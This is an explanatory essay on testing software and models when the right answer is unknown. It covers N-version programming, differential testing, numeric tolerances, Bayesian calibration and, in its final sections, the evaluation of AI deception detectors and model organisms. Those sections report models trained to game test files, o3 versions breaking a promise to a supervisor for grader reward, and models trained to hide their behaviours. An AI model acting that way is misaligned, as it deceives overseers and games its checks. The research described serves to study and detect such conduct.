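In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers were already relying on pairs of programs, such as the two that controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310's wings. That system disconnected if the two programs' outputs differed by more than a set threshold for long enough. Detecting a difference was enough, because the crew could land safely without the system. Others proposed running two programs on huge numbers of test cases and accepting every output on which the programs agreed.

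In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million more tests and compared each program's 241 results per test with those of a trusted program. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99 percent of the tests.

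Two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations. On two tests, eight versions failed.

In Knight and Leveson's published counts, version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 tests, and version 20, from the University of California, Irvine, failed 936. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3, but version 20 failed all 323 tests that version 8 failed. A tester who compared only these two versions could have missed every failure of version 8. Some might still have shown up as differences, because Knight and Leveson counted failures on the same test whether or not the wrong outputs matched.

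One fault, shared by four of the 27 student programmers, came from comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The students had to use a comparison function with limited precision, so that harmless rounding differences would not look like failures. Angles of 0.01 and 0.02 radians differ by a factor of two, but their cosines are 0.99995 and 0.99980, which the function can treat as equal.

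Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. Supporters of the method disputed the result, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. They used 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 initial tests.

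| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more versions should fail, if independent | About 127 | About 115 |
| Tests on which two or more versions did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

Many of the AI programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the circle through (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain all three points. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by agents from several companies. Language models used as judges also share errors.

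Ron and colleagues found that majority votes still helped. A single version failed 387 of the million tests on average, and a trio voting by majority failed 131. But one version caused more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173 each. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed, but 10,296 of these contained at least two versions that never failed on their own.

### Searching for inputs on which models disagree

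In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to neural networks. They tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks, including recognising photographs, steering a car and detecting malicious files. Their program searched for inputs that would make networks built for the same task disagree.

The search starts with an unlabelled input that all the networks classify in the same way. It picks one network at random and tries to increase

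(sum of the other networks' confidence in the original class) − λ × (the chosen network's confidence in it)

where λ sets how much weight the second part gets. The program calculates how each part of the input affects this quantity, changes the input slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats until the networks disagree. It also tries to activate parts of the networks that earlier tests did not reach. For photographs, Pei and colleagues allowed only changes that should leave the right answer the same, such as different lighting or small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. One steering network correctly turned left on a road scene but turned right, towards the guardrail, when the same picture was slightly darker.

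Starting from 2,000 inputs, the search found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network. These numbers do not measure how often the networks fail in normal use, because the search looked for inputs near the boundary between two answers. A disagreement also proves less here than it does for two programs with exact requirements. At least one network is wrong about the picture, but developers expect some errors from any learned model. The method also works poorly on nearly identical networks. When two networks' training data differed by one image out of 60,000, the search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

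Pei and colleagues also used disagreements to find wrong training labels. They trained one network on correctly labelled digits and another on a copy in which 30 percent of the nines were labelled "1". They then generated images that one network classified as a nine and the other as a one, and searched the training set for similar images. The method identified 95.6 percent of the mislabelled images, but it required a clean copy of the data for comparison.

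### One model on several software back ends

Pham, Lutellier and colleagues (2019), in *CRADLE*, compared software libraries instead of models. They ran the same trained model on TensorFlow, CNTK and Theano, which are back ends, the libraries that carry out a model's calculations. This test has a much more exact specification than the task itself, because once training has fixed a model's internal numbers, its formula determines the output for each input. If the formula yields "7" for a picture of a one, a correct back end must also output "7". A large difference between two back ends therefore points to a software fault, whatever the picture shows.

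In one case, TensorFlow's output for a photograph of a petri dish was "petri dish", while CNTK's was "analog clock". The cause was an error in a step that divides numbers by a measure of their spread. The correct divisor is √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, but the code for CNTK added ε after taking the square root, giving √(variance) + ε. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.001, the two are almost equal. With a variance of 0.0001, the correct divisor is 0.033 and the faulty one is 0.011, so the result is about three times the correct value.

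Accuracy scores can hide such a fault. A model that identifies dog breeds was right 29.9 percent of the time on both TensorFlow and CNTK, even though this bug changed some of its answers. The pictures it newly got right offset the ones it newly got wrong. Comparing outputs picture by picture revealed the problem.

Small differences between back ends are normal, so Pham and colleagues needed a rule for deciding which ones to investigate. They gave each output 16 points if the correct label ranked first, 8 if second, 4 if third, 2 if fourth, 1 if fifth, and none if lower. They compared the scores from two back ends and chose a threshold that caught as many real inconsistencies as possible without false alarms on their models. This rule misses a fault if both back ends rank the correct label below fifth.

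Across 30 models, they found 12 bugs, five of which caused crashes. Seca describes a successor, Audee, that also altered the models and inputs and found 26 previously unknown bugs.

Developers still use this kind of comparison, now often to test compilers that rewrite a model so that it runs faster. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) compares a model's outputs under different optimisations and on different hardware. It treats a difference of more than 0.001 in any output number as a possible bug. The official tests of TVM, a widely used compiler, use the same threshold.

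### References that are approximate models

In the sciences, developers often train a fast model to imitate a slower physical one, and score the fast model by how closely its output matches the slower model's. The slower model is only approximately right, so the fast model can score well partly by reproducing the slower model's errors.

A learned force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Its reference values usually come from density functional theory, which calculates these quantities from the electron density. The theory has to approximate part of the energy. One popular approximation, PBE, typically overestimates the spacing between atoms in a solid by about 1 percent, which makes the volume about 3 percent too large.

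Suppose a material has a measured density of 3.00 grams per cubic centimetre, and PBE gives 2.91. A learned model that predicts 2.92 is within 0.4 percent of its PBE reference but 2.7 percent below the measured value. It would score better against that reference than a model that predicted the measured density exactly.

Learned weather models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were trained on ERA5, a reanalysis of past weather. A reanalysis combines observations with a physical forecasting model to estimate conditions across a grid, including places without instruments. ERA5's grid points are about 31 kilometres apart, too far to capture the strongest winds near the centre of a tropical cyclone, so its peak winds tend to be too low. If instruments measured 60 metres per second and ERA5 gave 45, a forecast of 46 would score much better against ERA5 than a more accurate forecast of 58.

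Checking against experiments or weather stations can reveal these errors. The tester should score the reference on the same measurements, to separate the error the learned model inherited from the error it added. The best weather stations are ones whose readings did not go into the reanalysis. Even then, some difference is expected, because a station measures conditions at one point while a grid value represents a larger area.

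### Choosing a tolerance

Even two correct programs can give slightly different numbers, because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Testers therefore usually accept an output if

|output − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|

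where a is a fixed allowance and r is an allowance relative to the size of the reference. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a default r of 0.016 for one common 16-bit number format, and an a of 0.00001. If the reference is 2, it accepts outputs within about 0.032.

Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, studied how well such tolerances work for kernels, short programs that carry out one step of a model's calculations on a graphics chip. A test in vLLM, a library for running language models, set both allowances to 0.5, so a reference of 2 would accept anything from 0.5 to 3.5. The test missed a bug that read from the wrong place in memory, though probably not mainly because of the tolerance. It had checked only a small part of the output, and Shi caught the bug in 75 of 80 runs by using the same tolerance on inputs that triggered it.

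Tolerances can also be too tight. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24 percent of correct runs of kernels from Liger, another library, often because the reference was less accurate than the kernel. In one case the kernel returned 0.00146484 and a high-precision calculation gave 0.00146491, but the 16-bit PyTorch reference was 0.0018158, about 24 percent too high. Calculating the reference at higher precision avoids this error.

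A single tolerance may not suit every input. For one kernel, correct programs needed a tolerance of only 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs but 0.125 on inputs with very little variation, which magnify rounding errors. Using 0.125 for every input could hide errors on ordinary inputs up to 20 times larger than the tolerance they need.

Shi's alternative, numoracle, calculates a separate allowance for each output number from the calculation and its inputs. Shi put deliberate faults into Liger's kernels and compared numoracle with fixed tolerances:

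| How the tolerance was chosen | Faults caught (of 53) | Correct runs rejected, main inputs | Correct runs rejected, low-variation inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance, from a few ordinary inputs | 53 | 20% | 88% |
| In hindsight, to suit the main inputs and known faults | 52 | 0% | 70% |
| Separately for each output (numoracle) | 50 | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows use PyTorch's results as the reference. Shi also tried 400 other ways of setting a fixed tolerance. Those that rejected no more than 1 percent of correct runs in any group of inputs caught at most 31 of the 53 faults.

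The new method's checks typically took about 83 times as long as running the kernel, and a tester has to write down where the calculation rounds its numbers. A mistake in an early version of one such description caused false alarms. The deliberate faults may also differ from the ones programmers make, although numoracle detected six of seven past bugs from the Liger and Unsloth libraries.

### Statistical tests for random outputs

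When a system's outputs vary between runs, a tester can set a limit on the failure rate. As with clean control items in an audit, 300 independent runs without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most about 1 percent. A system that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of no failures in n runs, and 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 4.9 percent.

The runs must be independent and come from the conditions that matter. Repeating one question 300 times tests only that question, and reusing the same random seed may reproduce the same result.

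Requiring zero failures can reject a good system. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the 1 percent limit, would fail at least once in 300 runs about 26 percent of the time. A tester could instead run it 780 times and allow up to three failures. This gives the same protection against a failure rate above 1 percent, and the system with the 0.1 percent rate would pass about 99 percent of the time. The tester has to choose the number of runs and the number of failures allowed before starting, because adding runs until the result looks good removes the guarantee.

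*ProCerDCL* (2026) uses this kind of test for deep-learning compilers. The test checks whether the probability of a deviation stays below a chosen limit, which does not require estimating that probability accurately.

For very rare failures, the number of runs needed becomes impractical. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Combining several programs does not solve this, because the calculation would assume that they fail independently, which experiments cannot confirm for such rare failures.

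### Flaky tests and how developers set thresholds

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Suppose a correct training program produces models with an average accuracy of 91 percent and a standard deviation of 1 point. A test that requires at least 90 percent will fail about 16 percent of the time. Lowering the requirement to 88 percent nearly eliminates these false alarms, but a program with a bug that reduces average accuracy to 89 percent would then pass about 84 percent of the time.

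Averaging nine independent training runs reduces the standard deviation to a third of a point. With the requirement back at 90 percent, the correct program would fail only about 0.1 percent of the time, and the faulty one would pass about 0.1 percent of the time. This takes nine times as much computing. Fixing the random seed takes less computing and makes the result repeatable, but the test then covers only one of the many possible runs.

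Saikat Dutta and colleagues, whose research Shi cites, identified poorly chosen numerical limits as a cause of flaky tests. Their tool FLEX sets limits using extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates how large the rarest deviations are likely to be.

Developers more often pick tolerances by hand and relax them later. Shi searched the histories of 11 libraries for changes to numerical tolerances in tests and checked a sample by hand. After correcting for search errors, Shi estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. Some of the loosening was probably justified, since a tolerance can start out too tight.

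Setting the limit from the errors of earlier correct runs is more systematic, but it works only if later inputs are similar. Shi tested a limit of 1.5 times the error that only 5 percent of earlier correct runs exceeded. With errors measured against PyTorch's results, this limit rejected 31 to 41 percent of later correct runs in three libraries, and at least 90 percent on inputs with very little variation.

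## Test cases with a planted answer

A tester who cannot find the right answer to a case can sometimes choose the answer first and build the case around it. Chen did this by planting defects in τ-bench's scoring function and counting how many the checks caught. Statisticians use the same approach to test programs whose correct output nobody can calculate. AI researchers use it for properties of a language model that nobody can determine by outside observation, such as whether a false statement was a deliberate lie.

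### Simulated data with a known parameter

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the data arrive. A program uses the data to update the prior to a new distribution, the posterior. For most realistic models nobody can write down the exact posterior, so the program returns random draws from it. A bug can make it draw from the wrong distribution without any visible sign.

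An obvious test is to choose a true value, simulate data from it, and check whether the posterior interval contains that value. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) show in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* that a single such test can mislead. In an example adapted from theirs, the unknown quantity has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and one measurement adds noise with variance 1. Suppose the true value is 0 and the measurement is 2.1. The correct posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so its central 80 percent interval runs from 0.14 to 1.96 and misses the true value. A faulty program that sets both variances to 10 gives an interval from −1.8 to 3.9, which contains the true value.

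Simulation-based calibration repeats the test for many true values:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from that value.
3. Run the program on the dataset and take L draws from its posterior.
4. Count the draws that are smaller than the true value. This count is the rank, which can be anything from 0 to L.

If the program is correct, the true value and the L draws all come from the same distribution for any given dataset, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the L + 1 numbers. With nine draws there are ten possible ranks, and in 1,000 repetitions each should occur about 100 times. As in other tests of random outputs, the tester has to allow for chance. For a correct program, the count for any one rank would fall between about 76 and 125 in 99 percent of cases.

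The shape of an uneven histogram helps to identify the defect:

| Histogram of ranks | Likely defect |
|---|---|
| Too many middle ranks | The program's posteriors are too wide |
| Too many low and high ranks | The posteriors are too narrow |
| Too many high ranks only | The draws are too low |
| Too many low ranks only | The draws are too high |
| Spikes at the very ends | Successive draws are correlated, so they carry less information than independent ones |

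If the posteriors are bell curves with half the correct width, the true value falls in their lowest tenth about 26 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. With twice the correct width, it falls there 0.5 percent of the time.

Talts and colleagues found that one fast approximate method was strongly biased even on simple linear regression. Another, INLA, showed no obvious problem in a histogram for simulated surveys of HIV in Kenya, but a more sensitive plot showed slightly too many low ranks. They considered INLA a good approximation for Kenya, where about 5.4 percent of people had HIV, but not for a country with a rate of 0.1 percent. Their test takes a lot of computing, since the program has to analyse 1,000 or more simulated datasets before it analyses the real one.

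### Defects that the ranks do not reveal

A program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior will pass the check, because the true value came from the prior too. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows how the errors cancel. The true value tends to rank high among the draws when the simulated data are high and low when the data are low, but over all the datasets the ranks are uniform.

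Their remedy is to rank a quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameter. The most useful is usually the likelihood, the probability of the dataset given a parameter value. The true value tends to fit its dataset better than random draws from the prior, so its likelihood ranks too high. Ranking the likelihood exposed the fault after a handful of simulations. When a program ignored one data point out of three, it took about 20 simulations to detect the fault. When it ignored one out of 20, the likelihood of the whole dataset still showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the fault fairly quickly.

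Ranking each parameter separately also misses wrong correlations. A program could get the separate distributions of two parameters right but treat them as unrelated when they should rise and fall together. Also ranking the likelihood, or the sum of the two parameters, can reveal this error. Modrák and colleagues proved that for any error in the posterior, some data-dependent quantity will expose it, but the one in their proof requires the correct posterior, which the tester does not have.

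Simulation-based calibration compares the code that generates the data with the code that analyses it. If both contain the same wrong assumption, the ranks will still be uniform, just as two programs with the same bug will agree. For the same reason, the test cannot show whether real data follow the model. A program may also work on most datasets the prior makes plausible but fail on the one the analyst has collected. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, propose a version that checks the inference for the observed data.

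### What would count as a labelled lie

To test a lie detector for language models, a researcher needs examples of deliberate lies and of honest statements. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. The label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, because a false statement may be a mistake.

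On their account, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict the system's behaviour. Evidence for a label must therefore include what the system does when circumstances change. They illustrate this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it gave up when its owner was clearly sceptical, that would be some evidence that it was responding to what the owner believed.

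Existing datasets rarely contain this kind of evidence. In one study, researchers trained a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice, but those answers may be only a reflex. Other datasets depend on role-play. In an item from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, so it may have been writing fiction. MASK would still label the answer dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it often answered "AI safety researcher".

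A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told in its prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it maintained this under most questioning. A tester who assumed that Gemini still believed it was Gemini would label these answers as lies. Smith and colleagues think the prompt more likely changed the model's belief, which would make the answers honest.

They considered five ways round these problems and found each useful but insufficient:

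| Remedy | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive | The tester still has to establish what the model believes |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Deception that the model does not write down gets the label "honest" |
| Train a known belief into the model | The tester has to check that the model really holds it |
| Study behaviour in realistic tasks | There are more possible explanations for what the model does |
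| Develop the detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises | Testing this requires labelled examples of strategic deception |

### Models with an instilled trait

Researchers have nevertheless widely used the third remedy. A model organism is a language model trained to have a particular trait or belief, so that researchers can check whether a measuring method finds it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses model organisms to test a measure of reward-seeking. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues the grader's approval acts the same as one that follows the developers' intentions.

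The researchers separated the two by giving opposite beliefs to two copies of the same model. They trained each copy on thousands of AI-written articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python language, and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on a preference, so the copies could not simply imitate what they had read. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies write comprehensions, the measure is

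logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R))

For example, rates of 80 and 40 percent give 1.8. A positive figure means that the grader's supposed preference has more influence than the users'.

An earlier version failed because it described only one party's preference, and the models assumed that the other parties agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions and inferred that the leadership wanted them too.

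To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the user-pleasing version appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the measure, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the user-pleasing trait was the weakest of the three in separate checks. This is plausible, but training plants an answer much less exactly than drawing a number from a prior does, so when the measure and the planted answer disagree, either could be wrong.

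Two models from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research provided a more independent test. Their training had rewarded them for passing programming tests, and they had learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the grader's supposed preference shifted how often the models used comprehensions by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in Redwood's version. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in Redwood's version. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the training had affected its gpt-oss model more strongly.

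The researchers then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 for which nobody knew the answer, taken from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
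|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations for the growing gap, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none adequate. However, the result comes from a single training run, and they did not check broadly whether the documents had changed the models in unintended ways.

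### Whether planted traits resemble natural ones

The main objection to model organisms is that a method may find a planted trait only because of how researchers planted it. Højmark and colleagues used relatively little training data, and they suspect that their three organisms therefore learned surface patterns instead of deep preferences.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence for the objection in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared the activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it reads) of 33 model organisms with those of the models they were made from. Even on the first few words of unrelated web text, the average difference indicated the subject of the extra training. An AI investigator that had this information and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject for 91 percent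 of the organisms. An investigator without the information identified it for only 39 percent, even with 50 questions. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no such trace.

The likely cause is that all the training examples for an organism share a subject, so the model learns to keep that subject constantly active. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, though in one model it also weakened the planted belief. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found mixing less dependable. In eight comparisons using one detection tool, it made the trait harder to find in two and easier in two, and made little difference in four.

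Their study used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but the tools still found it much more easily in some models than in others. The habit was usually among the hardest to detect when it was built into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural trait would arise, or when a fresh model learned it from the ordinary answers of a model that already had it. One tool identified the habit 16.3 percent of the time in models that learned it from another model's answers, compared with 41.1 percent in those trained directly.

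More realistic model organisms can be easier to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 organisms with hidden decision rules and found that the original training had damaged their ability to hold a conversation. When they retrained the organisms with a less damaging method, one tool, the logit lens, tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the organisms whose general abilities recovered most. An unrealistic organism can therefore make a method look worse than it is, as well as better.

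These results do not show how well any method works on natural traits. Testing that would require natural cases with known answers, which researchers lack for strategic deception. Redwood's models are closer to natural cases than most model organisms are, because they learned to cheat from rewards instead of demonstrations, but the researchers still chose training that encouraged cheating.

One reply is to plant the answer in several ways. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, using two methods to instil a behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it. Averaged over the tools they tested, an AI investigator succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest combination of methods and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest, the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with ordinary conversation alone. Since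 nobody knows which combination best resembles future models, they recommend testing on many. A tool that works on all of them is less likely to depend on one training method, although the methods could still share a flaw.

Wang and colleagues also try to make each organism more realistic by moving its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, part of the way back towards the original model:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

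With q at 1 the organism keeps the full trait, and with q at 0 it is the original model again. Intermediate values weaken the trait and make behaviour more normal. By this standard, an organism is more realistic the more it resembles the original model, but a trait that developed naturally over a long training run might change a model in ways that would count as damage by this standard.
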